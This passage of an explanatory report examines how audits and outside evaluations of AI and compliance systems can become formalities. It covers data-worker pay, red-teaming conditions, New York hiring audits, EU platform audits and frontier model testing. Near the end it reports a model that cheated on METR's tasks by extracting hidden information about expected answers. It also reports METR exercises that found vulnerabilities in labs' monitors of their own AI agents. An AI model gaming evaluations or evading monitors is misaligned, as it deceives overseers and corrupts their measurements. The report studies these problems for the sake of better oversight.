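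In that period, 369 clients made filings that relied on the firm's work, and at least 75% of those filings included audits or reviews that broke PCAOB standards. The firm and its owner settled without admitting or denying the findings. The firm agreed to pay $12 million and the owner $2 million, and both accepted permanent suspension from practising before the SEC as accountants.

The findings resemble the Delve allegations, except that the Delve reports allegedly matched each other across clients, while BF Borgers copied from the same client's earlier files. Five files from five BF Borgers clients might therefore have looked properly distinct. To catch the copying, a reviewer would have had to compare a client's file with the previous year's, which the AICPA's guidance now recommends for SOC 2 work.

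The fines total about $38,000 per client. If skipping the work saved the firm more than that on each client over two and a half years, the fines alone would not have made the fraud unprofitable, even if the firm was certain to be caught. The suspension, which permanently ended the firm's business with listed companies, was probably the heavier punishment. SOC 2 auditors can lose their licences too, but someone has to obtain their files first.

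### Fraud and shallow work

BF Borgers's conduct was fraud, and the conduct DeepDelver describes would be too if the allegations are true. Most thin assurance is probably neither. The storage company's auditor could fail the pharmacy chain in at least three ways:

| Kind of work | What the auditor does | What could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud | Checks nobody, but reports a sample of ten former employees | Asking for the working papers or the employees' records |
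| Nonconforming | Checks ten former employees at every client, whatever that client's main risk | Comparing several clients' files |
| Lawful but shallow | Tests every listed control properly, but the list leaves out the transcript database | Someone who knows the business reading the scope |

The chain's transcripts are equally exposed in all three cases, but the remedies differ. Heavier penalties might deter the fraud, but they wouldn't fix the missing database, because that auditor broke no rule. To fix that, the chain would have to read the audit's scope and object to it, and DeepDelver's experience suggests that many buyers don't.

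Automation makes fraud easier to repeat, since one false template can serve hundreds of clients. It also makes nonconforming work tempting, because a platform already offers the auditor a standard set of tests. It could make lawful but shallow work either better or worse. A platform that found the transcript database by scanning the client's cloud account would widen the audit's scope, while one that only offered a fixed menu of controls would make the database easier for everyone to overlook.

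### How much of this carries over to AI

The companies that sell security compliance may soon sell AI compliance too. Sacra expects AI governance to be the next big market for Vanta, another large compliance platform. The closest AI equivalent to a security audit is a certificate for an AI management system, which covers policies, responsibilities and records. A platform can fill in all of these from a template. A startup that clicked through ready-made security policies to win a contract could do the same with an AI policy, and its customers would have as little reason to read it.

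Software can reliably check many security controls because they come down to a setting or a record, such as whether a laptop's disk is encrypted. It has more trouble judging an AI system's behaviour, such as whether a chatbot's advice on a missed dose of medication is safe. Automation done honestly may therefore save less on AI evaluation than on SOC 2, and an assessor who offers the same steep discount deserves more suspicion.

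In one respect, an AI assessor who cuts corners is more likely to be caught than a security auditor who does. Any customer, journalist or rival can ask a public chatbot about taking methotrexate daily, but no outsider can look up when a storage company closed a former employee's account. A screenshot of one bad answer could embarrass an assessor who certified the chatbot without testing it. Outsiders can't run this check on systems closed to the public, such as a bank's internal credit model.

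SOC 2 has written criteria, licensed accountants and peer review, and the AICPA still had to warn reviewers about identical audits. AI assessors have no settled equivalent of these safeguards, although accreditation could eventually provide some of them.

Repeated text also went unnoticed partly because SOC 2 reports are confidential. Each of Delve's clients saw its own report, and a customer might see one or two others. Nobody outside could compare hundreds of them until the spreadsheet leaked, and then an ordinary text search was enough to find the repetition. The Illinois law on frontier AI requires developers to publish redacted audit reports, so anyone will be able to compare the largest companies' reports. No similar requirement applies to the pharmacy chain or to most of the businesses that will buy AI assurance.

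## How do pay and conditions in data work affect human evaluation of AI?

Checking a chatbot's advice on methotrexate, unlike checking a security setting, requires judging whether it could hurt a patient. AI models now do some of this grading, but people still judge many of the hard cases. Many of these people are data workers, with several contracts between them and the company whose system they are judging. Most research on data workers concerns training AI rather than testing it, but the findings should largely carry over because both often involve the same task of reading an answer and scoring it.

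### From the developer to the worker

Developers and assessors can buy human ratings from a vendor. The vendor finds workers directly or through a platform, and may in turn subcontract the work. GlobalLogic, for example, supplies Google with workers who check and rewrite its Gemini models' answers. Outlook Business' *Google's AI Moderators Fired for Demanding Better Pay, Trying to Unionise*, which summarises an investigation by *Wired*, reports that GlobalLogic at first paid its full-time "super raters" $28 to $32 an hour, and later hired new workers through other contractors for $18 to $22.

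Workers at the end of the chain may know very little about the job. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese-language feature about people who train AI, describes a writer it calls Katya, who took work through the data company Mercor. She signed a contract, passed a background check and installed monitoring software, then joined several hundred people writing questions for a chatbot, along with ideal answers and long lists of marking criteria. Her managers called the customer only "the client" and never told her what the project was for.

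Hiding the client's name from raters can be good practice, because they may favour a model if they know whose it is. Hiding the model's purpose is riskier, because a rater who doesn't know that a chatbot serves pharmacy customers has little reason to worry when its answer about methotrexate mentions only food.

### Crowd pay, expert pay and the clock

Crowd work usually pays per task. *Quantifying the Invisible Labor in Crowd Work* (2021) tracked 100 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. The median worker earned $3.76 an hour, or $2.83 after counting unpaid work such as searching for tasks and writing to clients.

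AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a union-backed survey of 160 US data workers from September 2025, found higher pay. The median was $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week. But 26% of respondents spent more than eight hours a week waiting for tasks, and only 30% said they were paid for that time. Someone who works 29 paid hours at $15 and waits eight unpaid hours earns about $11.76 an hour overall. A union survey may attract unhappy workers, so its percentages may not hold for the whole industry.

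Low-paid data workers can be skilled. *Data Work in Egypt* (2026) found that 60% of the workers it surveyed had a science or technical degree. Three in four depended on the platforms to pay their bills, although they averaged only 12.3 hours a week there.

A much better-paid market has grown alongside the crowd platforms. Recruiters now advertise up to $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys to teach and grade models, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). Mercor says about 30,000 professionals work through it each week. Few of them can be earning close to $400 an hour, and the advertisement that first led Katya to Mercor offered copywriting from $45.

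Better pay did not bring her much security. Her project stopped without warning after two days, and a manager later announced that it was cancelled. A few days later Mercor offered her another job, which she accepted because she was afraid of losing this work as well. The introductory video call was on a Sunday evening, 45 minutes after she signed, and she rated chatbot conversations until she had to sleep. This is one person's experience, but contracts can also make work and pay uncertain. *Auditing African Content Moderators' Working Conditions* (2026) describes contracts with uncertain renewals and pay that partly depended on unspecified targets.

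Good figures on turnover are hard to find. WageIndicator's *Ghostwork* describes a survey of more than 5,000 platform workers, 73% of whom belonged to a group who often do the work only temporarily or sporadically, some as a pastime. Much of the turnover may therefore be voluntary, but an assessor who relies on such workers still has to keep explaining the task to newcomers.

Time limits can undo the benefit of hourly pay. The *Guardian* interviewed ten of Google's raters in 2025. *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)* (2025) quotes the newspaper's account of one rater whose limit for each task fell from 30 minutes to 15. In those 15 minutes, she had to read, fact-check and rate about 500 words, sometimes more. In the union survey, more than half of the workers who had an estimated time per task said it was often too short for accurate work.

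### What careful work earns

Suppose a platform pays $0.50 for each chatbot answer that a worker rates. Reading an answer carefully takes six minutes, so a careful worker rates ten an hour and earns $5. A worker who skims takes a minute and a half per answer, rates 40 an hour and earns $20.

The platform might respond by hiding five check questions with known answers in each batch and paying for the batch only if the worker gets at least four right. A skimmer who is right 80% of the time passes 74% of batches and still expects about $15 an hour. A careful worker who is right 95% of the time passes 98% of batches and earns slightly less than $5. The checks cut the skimmer's income by a quarter, but skimming still pays three times as much as careful work.

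The platform could change the rate, the checks or both:

| Payment scheme | Skimmer's hourly pay | Careful worker's hourly pay |
|---|---|---|
| $0.50 an item, no checks | $20.00 | $5.00 |
| $0.50 an item, 4 of 5 checks right | $14.75 | $4.89 |
| $1.50 an item, 4 of 5 checks right | $44.24 | $14.66 |
| $0.50 an item, 18 of 20 checks right | $4.12 | $4.62 |
| $1.50 an item, 4 of 5 harder checks right | $11.25 | $14.66 |
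| $15 an hour | $15.00 | $15.00 |

Tripling the piece rate also triples the reward for skimming. Using 20 checks makes careful work pay slightly better than skimming, but it pays less than $5 an hour, so anyone with an alternative would leave. The harder checks are questions that skimmers get right only half the time and careful workers still get right 95% of the time. One example is a fluent, polite reply that leaves out the warning about taking methotrexate daily. Five of these checks discourage skimming more than 20 ordinary ones, and combined with a decent rate they make careful work the better choice.

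Hourly pay removes the reward for rushing, but it gives workers no financial reason to be careful, so the platform still needs checks. At six minutes an item, it costs the client $1.50 per item, the same as the higher piece rate. If a manager demands 40 items an hour, workers have to skim anyway.

The mix of check questions matters as much as their difficulty. The chatbot gave a dangerous answer in seven of the 60 methotrexate conversations. A worker who marked all 60 as safe without reading them would be right 88% of the time. If the platform picked its five checks at random from those conversations, this worker would pass about 90% of the time without catching any of the dangerous answers. The checks need to include a far higher share of dangerous answers than the real data does.

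Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, studied how hidden checks ("golden questions") can encourage careful work, using theory and a small experiment on Prolific, a platform used mainly by academic researchers. In their model, workers choose their effort knowing that a test is coming, so adding questions helps less than ordinary statistics would suggest. Ideally, the client could choose the workers' effort itself. The gap between that ideal outcome and the actual one shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of questions, so halving it takes three or four times as many, whereas errors in ordinary testing fall exponentially. Liu and colleagues recommend questions that have a nearly certain answer and look like the rest of the work. In their experiment, such questions revealed workers' behaviour better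 than the usual attention checks, which tell people to choose a particular option and are easy to spot.

### Experiments on pay and instructions

Experiments partly confirm that higher pay increases the amount of work people do but not its quality. *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (Ho, Suri and colleagues, 2015) summarises a study by Mason and Watts in which better-paid workers completed more tasks but did each one no better. *Pay rates and subject performance in social science experiments*, a later study that recruited Mechanical Turk workers at different pay rates, cites several studies that did find a benefit from higher pay when the work could be checked for accuracy.

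In one of those studies, Ho and colleagues planted 20 spelling mistakes in each of several articles and paid 1,000 workers on Mechanical Turk $0.50 to find them. Some could earn another $1 by finding at least 75% of the mistakes that other workers found. They caught 1.3 more mistakes on average than workers with no bonus, and so did workers who simply received the extra dollar. Ho and colleagues suggest that people try harder when they fear that a client will reject poor work, and harder still when more money is at stake. When workers without a bonus learned that one mistake was enough to get paid, they found 1.5 fewer.

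In tests of four different tasks, bonuses helped only where extra time led to better results. Extra time helps with proofreading because a second reading finds more mistakes, but it often doesn't help with judging medical advice. Even with a large bonus, a worker who has never heard of methotrexate could reread a chatbot's answer for an hour without noticing what is missing.

Clear instructions may improve annotators' accuracy more than bonus pay does. Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen (2023), in *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators*, asked 307 people to decide whether building entrances in 100 photographs were accessible to wheelchair users. One group was given only a vague standard that a wheelchair user must be able to enter without help. Another was given rules about steps, doorsteps and handrails. Accuracy was 74.9% with the standard and 85.6% with the rules, while the chance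 of a £3 bonus for accuracy raised average accuracy only from 78.2% to 80.1%.

However, Laux and colleagues had labelled the photographs according to their own rules, so part of the gain came from telling workers what counted as a right answer. A worker with the vague standard might reasonably accept a gentle ramp without a handrail and be marked wrong. Workers earned the bonus if they got at least eight out of ten randomly chosen photographs right. At the average accuracy for each group, a worker with clear rules had about an 84% chance of earning it, compared with about 52% for a worker with the vague standard. Workers can therefore lose a bonus because a client's instructions were poor.

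### When the rater is a language model

A worker can also save time by asking a chatbot to do the job. In evaluation, the client then gets another model's output instead of the human check it paid for. In 2023 Veselovsky and colleagues estimated that 33% to 46% of Mechanical Turk workers had used a language model when summarising a text.

Newer estimates of how many participants use AI vary widely between platforms. For *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran a five-minute survey about drones in the summer of 2025 and recorded what participants typed, copied and pasted. They suspected 8% of participants on Prolific of using AI, and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk. Both groups earned $1.25 for the survey and had approval rates above 98% from previous clients. The exact figures are uncertain because each group had only about 50 people and the researchers couldn't be sure who had used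 AI, but the gap is too large to be due to chance.

Neither the rate of pay nor a good approval score explains the difference. A client may approve work without noticing that AI wrote it, and the approval score is then of little use to the next client. The suspected AI users also took longer than other participants, so clients can't find them just by looking for people who finish too fast. They got a simple comprehension question right less often (67% against 91%).

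Xu and Malkin also tried blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk. Suspected AI use fell, but at least 27.5% of participants may still have used it, and 29.4% gave poor answers, such as "traffic jam" in reply to a question about data policy. Blocking copy and paste doesn't make workers more motivated to answer carefully. The study predates widely available AI agents that can fill in a form on their own.

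Clients may not know how often crowd workers submit AI-written answers. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), 44 of 100 researchers who had collected free-text answers from crowd workers said they had seen AI-written ones. The share was 60% among those with more than five years' experience, which suggests that some of the less experienced researchers had missed them.

Platforms can monitor workers more closely, but this can draw privacy complaints. *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the privacy group noyb filed five complaints in Europe in October 2026 about identity checks and monitoring on Outlier, a platform owned by Scale AI. Scale AI rejects the allegations, and regulators have not established any wrongdoing.

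### When disagreement is information

Platforms often treat a rater who disagrees with the others as a bad one. That is reasonable for spelling mistakes, but Liu and colleagues point out that language tasks usually have no clearly correct label, because people want different things from an answer.

Raters can also disagree because some of them know more. Suppose ten people rate the chatbot's reply about taking methotrexate with food. Eight find it helpful, and two, both pharmacists, call it dangerous. A majority vote records the reply as safe, and the vendor's software may flag both pharmacists as unreliable. If pay depends on agreement, they also lose money for being right, and will learn to guess what others will say. Ho and colleagues describe an experiment that tied pay to performance in four ways, and only docking workers' pay for disagreeing with others had a significant effect. Such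 penalties evidently change behaviour, so they are dangerous when the majority is wrong.

Experts can't settle some disagreements, such as whether a joke is offensive. People from different countries or religions may answer differently, and an average score hides this. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) recommends that evaluations take account of who the annotators are and how they work, because their decisions affect which cultural perspectives remain in the data. For example, an assessor could report that 10% of one group and 60% of another found an answer offensive, instead of giving a single average.

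A careless rater and a dissenting one can look identical in a spreadsheet. One way to tell them apart is to show both the same answer again a week later and ask them to explain their choice. The careless rater will often choose differently, while a pharmacist who objected to a missing warning will object to it again. This takes extra time, but hidden checks can't replace it. Those checks use questions with nearly certain answers, so they test whether a rater is paying attention, not how well the rater judges difficult cases.

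### What red-teamers see and what they can report

A red-teamer has to make up harmful requests as well as read the replies. To find out whether a chatbot will help a white supremacist write propaganda, for example, a tester may spend hours writing as one. In *When Testing AI Tests Us*, Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025) argue that this can be harder on people than moderating content somebody else wrote. They cite reports of guilt, nightmares and intrusive thoughts among red-teamers. They also describe a virtual-reality version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, in which people showed physical signs of stress when giving electric shocks to a character they knew wasn't real, even when it communicated only by text.

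The effects vary between people and projects. Red-teamers in an early Anthropic study felt positive about their tasks, as Pendse and colleagues acknowledge. In *AURA* (2024), a survey of 67 people who worked with harmful content, eight of the nine red-teamers had dealt with hate speech, and eight with self-harm. These studies looked at the workers' wellbeing, not at how many faults they missed, but a distressed tester might well avoid the worst topics, or quit and take their experience with them. Only 23% of workers in the union survey had health insurance from their employer. Warnings would at least let people decline such tasks, but *Worker Discretion Advised* (2025), which interviewed task designers, workers and platform staff, found that the three groups had different expectations about how to give them.

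Secrecy makes it harder for testers to raise problems. Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024), in *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*, note that non-disclosure agreements may stop a company's own red-teamers from voicing concerns publicly. They also see companies moving red-teaming to outside data-work vendors, often overseas, where the work is harder to trace and protect. Some secrecy is justified because publishing a working attack could help criminals, but a tester who can't get an answer from a supervisor may have nowhere else to raise the problem.

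The instructions can also limit what a tester finds. *Organization Matters* (2025) draws on interviews with 17 people involved in red-teaming in China. One worked for a social media company where each team member monitored an assigned list of keywords and discussed nothing beyond it. Another received four or five thousand banned terms and wrote prompts to see whether a government chatbot would repeat them. The study describes this as a "checkbox-driven culture of compliance". Such a test would miss a dangerous answer that contains no banned terms, such as advice to take a lethal dose.

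Two of the interviewees worked for outsourcing firms, and both described pressure to hold back. One said that on the fifth day of a test his boss hinted that they should let the defenders win to avoid trouble later. The other's team got into a weather-prediction system and paused its sensors. Managers were furious and ordered the team to stop attacking, although the defenders had no way to fix the flaw. Two people in one country can't show how common this is. But most interviewees said that red-teaming began only once the software was built, when serious findings are expensive and unwelcome.

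Even an honest client can miss a problem it didn't ask testers to look for. A tester checking a pharmacy chatbot for wrong doses might notice that it has revealed another customer's prescriptions, but have nowhere to record this if the form only has boxes for dosage errors. Writing it up might take half an hour. At $0.50 an item, a careful worker who would have completed five items in that time loses $2.50, and a skimmer who would have completed 20 loses $10. An assessor could add a box for unexpected problems, pay testers for the time they spend reporting them, and name someone who has to reply.

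### Do screening, training and expert pay solve the problem?

Vendors can argue that much of this describes an older kind of crowd work, and that they now recruit doctors, lawyers and engineers, check their backgrounds, train them for each project and pay them enough that nobody needs to rush.

Part of this argument is right. Prolific's much lower rate of suspected AI use suggests that an assessor can avoid a lot of bad work by choosing its platform carefully. Expertise also helps where effort alone can't, as with methotrexate. An expert paid a good hourly wage has less to gain from skimming than a worker paid $0.50 an item.

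Raters who know a subject may still not pay attention. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026) had workers rate AI answers to tasks from their own occupations. The researchers threw out and recollected about 43% of the data, for reasons such as repetitive ratings, implausible time estimates and contradictory answers. They could afford to replace it, but a vendor on a fixed fee would have an obvious reason to set a lower standard, since at that rate it would have to collect about 175 ratings to keep 100.

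Screening for experience may also help less than vendors suggest. In the wheelchair experiment, clear rules improved accuracy about six times as much as previous annotation experience did. That task was simple, though, and medical judgement may well be different.

In the union survey, 87% of workers said they regularly got tasks they weren't adequately trained for. Those workers were mostly not highly paid experts, but Katya's second project suggests that experts may also be given work that doesn't match their skills. Mercor had recruited her as a writer, and she ended up rating conversations in which people who seemed to be in Malaysia and Vietnam practised their English. A vendor's range of specialists helps a client only if the vendor assigns each job to someone with the right expertise.

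The higher cost of experts also gives the client a reason to have them read fewer transcripts. If a pharmacist earns $100 an hour and spends six minutes on each transcript, 2,000 transcripts cost $20,000, compared with $1,000 at the crowd rate. The pharmacy chain could have the pharmacist read every conversation about a high-risk drug and leave the rest to cheaper raters. That would be sensible as long as the pharmacist chooses which drugs are high-risk and reads a random sample of the other conversations.

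Before signing a contract, the chain could ask the vendor's experts to rate a batch containing the seven dangerous replies about methotrexate, without telling them how many there are. If they miss most of the seven, their qualifications do not justify their hourly rate.

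## Have AI audits and outside model tests already become formalities?

Some AI assurance already has a track record. New York City has required audits of hiring software since 2023, the European Union requires yearly audits of the largest online platforms, and leading AI developers let outsiders test many of their models before release. None of this is yet on the scale of financial auditing, so if any of these checks have become formalities, the causes are something other than size.

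### New York's audits of hiring tools

Suppose the pharmacy chain uses software to decide which applicants for shop jobs get an interview. Under New York City's Local Law 144, the chain may use the software in the city only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) explains that the chain must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates.

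The auditor's main task is to calculate impact ratios. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) defines an impact ratio as the rate at which a tool selects people in one race or gender category, divided by the highest rate for any category. If the tool invites 300 of 1,000 men (30%) and 300 of 1,200 women (25%), the ratio for women is 25 ÷ 30, or 0.83. American employment lawyers often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, but Local Law 144 sets no pass mark. The chain could publish a ratio of 0.4 and go on using the tool without breaking this particular law.

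Most possible faults in a hiring tool don't affect the ratio. A tool that picked applicants at random would score almost perfectly, because the calculation doesn't measure whether the people picked can do the job. The required categories also don't include age or disability.

The city's rules also let several employers pool their data in one audit, which can hide a problem at one of them. Suppose the tool invites 40 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women at the pharmacy chain, a ratio of 0.5. Other employers using the same tool together have 900 applicants of each sex, and it invites 180 of the men and 216 of the women. In the pooled data, the tool invites 22% of men and 23.6% of women, so the chain can publish an audit in which women do slightly better than men.

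An auditor could look further, since the city did not specify how to examine the algorithm, what evidence to collect or how to interpret it. But an employer that only needs the ratios has little reason to pay for more. The audit firm Eticas has written software to produce the tests the law requires. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) describe the tool in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* and discuss the law's weaknesses, including its choice of metrics and the reliability of the data.

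### Audits that never appeared

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers. The students found audit reports from 18 of them and notices to applicants from 13. The law covers only tools that replace human judgement or substantially assist it, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. An employer with no posted audit may have no such tool, may have decided that its tool is exempt, or may be ignoring the law. An outsider can't tell which, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

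The same discretion makes the posted audits hard to interpret. Nearly all of them reported impact ratios above 0.8. Most hiring tools may do well on this measure, but an employer that got a bad ratio could also have decided that the law did not apply to it and left its audit unposted.

Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 experts and practitioners for *Auditing Work*, which predates the interview study on professional standards described in the opening section. Auditors had great trouble getting data from employers and from the vendors that build the tools. People in the field also disagreed about who counted as a legitimate auditor. Groves and colleagues blamed industry lobbying for a definition of covered tools so narrow that most companies considered theirs exempt.

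The city has done little to find out who is breaking the law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published a review that called the city's enforcement "ineffective", as quoted in DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's team looked at 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, while the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had found one. Public complaints are a poor substitute for inspections because applicants, according to the Comptroller's summary (reposted by 100 Percent Bronx, 2025), often don't know that an AI tool has screened them.

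The Comptroller made 13 recommendations, and the city has promised improvements, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. DLA Piper has told employers that they may face stricter enforcement, but it would take another survey like the students' to show whether more employers now post audits.

Missing audits and shallow audits need different remedies. Stricter enforcement would lead to more audits, but they would still be the same narrow calculation, and better auditors can't help if an employer never hires one. Even when completed on time, a New York audit does badly on the four tests from the opening section. Its scope is identical for every tool, no decision depends on the result, and the law requires the auditor to be independent but does little to establish their competence. The audit still has some value because it can reveal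 a serious problem, such as a large gap between groups. Outsourcing and scale did not cause its limits, since the city wrote them into the law before there was much of an audit industry.

### Yearly audits of the largest platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) demands much more. It requires online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million users in the EU to pay for an independent audit every year. The audits cover a long list of duties, such as labelling advertisements and assessing a service's risks to society. Many of these duties concern AI systems, including those that choose what users see.

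Large accounting firms have done most of the Digital Services Act (DSA) audits. In the first round, according to DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025), EY audited Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, Pinterest and Snapchat, KPMG audited TikTok, and Deloitte audited LinkedIn. X hired a different kind of firm, FTI Consulting.

In *From regulation to reality*, van Rietschoten, van Beemdelust and Klein Tank (2024), three members of KPMG's Dutch firm, counted negative reports for 18 of the 19 platforms in the first round of audits, so if those 18 were paying for reassurance, they didn't get it. Compact (2026) names Wikipedia as the exception.

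That count makes the auditors look harsher than they were, because a negative conclusion on a single duty makes the overall opinion negative. KPMG (2026) counted conclusions on individual duties and found that only 11% were negative in the first round, while 72% were positive and the rest were positive with comments. If each audit covered 25 duties, each with an independent 11% chance of a negative conclusion, 95% of platforms would get a negative overall opinion, which is almost exactly 18 out of 19.

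In the second round, the share of negative opinions fell to 6% and the positive share rose to 79%. KPMG, which is one of the auditors, calls this a steady improvement. Platforms may well have fixed problems that the auditors criticised, but as with the fall in American deficiency rates, the figures can't show whether conduct improved or auditors became more lenient. The group of platforms has also changed slightly, and KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* covers 21 platforms and two search engines.

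Critics have found cases where passing an audit means little. DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* compares how auditors checked a rule on influencer marketing at eight platforms. The auditors interpreted the rule differently and tested compliance with different degrees of rigour, yet they passed all eight platforms. At least some of those passes probably rest on weak tests, though the comparison can't show that any platform was breaking the rule.

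X's change of auditor is the best evidence that a platform can react badly to criticism. DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025) describes FTI's first report on X as relatively critical. FTI gave negative opinions even on matters that the European Commission was still investigating, including X's handling of systemic risks. This went against a norm that EY, Deloitte and KPMG were trying to set through an industry coalition. X hired another auditor for the second round.

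X may have had other reasons for changing auditors. Of the 19 services that had published two rounds of reports, only X and AliExpress changed auditors. The other 17 kept theirs, although nearly all had received a negative overall opinion. An auditor can evidently criticise a platform without losing the client, at least when the client expects that kind of criticism. But other auditors will have noticed what happened to FTI.

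DSA audits do much better than New York's on the four tests. The scope is wide, the auditors find failures, and the platforms have to publish the results. After a negative opinion, the auditor must recommend specific measures, and the platform must adopt them or explain in writing why it won't. The auditors are weakest at judging evidence. Accountants know how to check whether a company followed a procedure, but they have no settled standard for judging whether a platform has properly assessed its effect on teenagers.

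### Certificates for AI management systems

A certificate under ISO/IEC 42001 covers how a company manages AI, not how its systems behave. If the pharmacy chain applied for one, an auditor would read documents, interview staff and sample some records, looking for things like risk assessments and a routine for correcting problems. The certifier would then normally return each year for a shorter check until the certificate came up for renewal after three years.

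This could turn up something important, because a competent auditor should notice if nobody at the chain had considered the risk of wrong doses. But if the chain had written down the risk, chosen a safeguard and recorded a test of it, its procedures could satisfy the standard even if the chatbot still accepted a daily dose of methotrexate.

A company also chooses which of its activities the certificate covers. The chain could certify the team that forecasts demand for cough medicine and leave out the chatbot, and a customer who saw only the logo would not know. Certifiers can refuse or withdraw a certificate over serious failures, so the result of an audit can change a decision. But the full audit reports are usually confidential, so outsiders can't count how often certifiers find problems, though they can for the DSA audits.

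None of this makes the certificate fraudulent or even a formality. It fails the second of the four tests only when someone relies on it as evidence of how a model behaves. Buyers seem likely to make that mistake often, because a certificate is cheaper to obtain and easier to understand than a set of graded transcripts.

### A few days before launch

Outside tests of frontier models come closest to what most people imagine as independent AI testing. The main evaluators include METR, an American nonprofit that studies what AI systems can do on their own; Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behaviour; and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body.

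AI auditors and outside testers often have very little time. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, lists the testing periods that developers and evaluators had made public. An AI model did most of the research and a person spot-checked it, so individual entries may be wrong.

| Model | Launch | Outside evaluator | Time for testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
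| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AISI and Apollo Research | Less than a week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

Evaluators had only days in 2024 too, so these figures don't show that testing has become less thorough. They also leave out tests whose length nobody published.

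A short testing window mostly limits the scope of the work. An evaluator with three days can run existing tests, but has little chance to study the new model, form a suspicion and build an experiment around it. Apollo received a first version of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026, 12 days before launch, and had even less time for the testing itself. It expected the necessary experiments to take a long time to develop, so it declined to give a formal assessment, whereas an assessor interested only in the fee would have run its standard tests and sent in a report. Anthropic reported this in the system card, the document that a developer publishes about a new model, and released the model anyway.

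### What evaluators could see, and what they could publish

For its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, METR (2026) had access to the final model, a "railfree" version, and the model's raw chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before answering. OpenAI also answered a questionnaire. METR therefore saw much more than a customer does, but less than Brundage and colleagues envision when they define frontier AI auditing as verification based on "deep, secure access".

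METR wanted to estimate the model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes half the time. But the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same setup, for example by extracting hidden information about the expected answers. The estimate was about 11 hours when METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours (95% confidence interval 13 to 11,400 hours) when it excluded those attempts, and more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success.

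METR published all three figures and said that none was a robust measurement. An assessor filling in a template could have followed the usual method and reported only the 11.3-hour figure. METR still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, but it based that conclusion partly on other test scores that OpenAI had supplied and on the general trend in AI capabilities.

The contract gave OpenAI the right to review and approve METR's post. METR says that both sides understood this as a check for confidential information, and that the review changed none of its conclusions. But it acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, so it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". After the similar GPT-5 evaluation, Sato, who works at METR, listed what METR had redacted, including details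 of an "assurance checklist" and some longer extracts of the model's reasoning. Sato said the redactions had not affected the conclusions.

The terms of outside reviews vary. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, a model that anyone can download and modify, it asked METR to review its experiments on whether criminals could retrain the model to be dangerous. METR (2025) made 17 recommendations and describes the review's scope as intentionally narrow, with OpenAI's guidelines defining which recommendations counted as relevant.

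A pilot project with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026 was at the other extreme. It examined the risk that AI agents might deliberately cause harm inside the companies that build them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) says that the pilot involved more direct access to non-public information, and more editorial independence, than earlier outside evaluations. The companies decided which of their secrets METR could publish, but a separate summary by METR (2026) says they "had no editorial control".

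Testers also seem to find more when they have more time and access. In March 2026 a METR employee finished a three-week attempt to defeat some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. In October METR reported a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, with similar results. Neither exercise tested a model before launch, so the comparison with pre-launch tests is loose, but a checkbox exercise would not have found the vulnerabilities.

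### Did any finding change a release?

An evaluator's findings can change a developer's documents. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR (2026) reviewed the argument and found the evidence inadequate. A staff survey Anthropic relied on was too small and its questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still accepted the conclusion because of its own tests and other evidence that had appeared since. It published its original criticism with an updated review, and expected Anthropic to revise the report. But METR's review came out in May, and the model in question, Claude Opus 4.6, had been on sale since February.

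Findings can also lead to a fix that outside testers may not have time to check. In April 2026 OpenAI said it had dealt with a weakness in GPT-5.5's defences against misuse for hacking. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that AISI could not properly test the final version of those defences before launch. OpenAI said its own outside red-teamers had confirmed that the defences worked, which may be true, but the public had only OpenAI's word for it.

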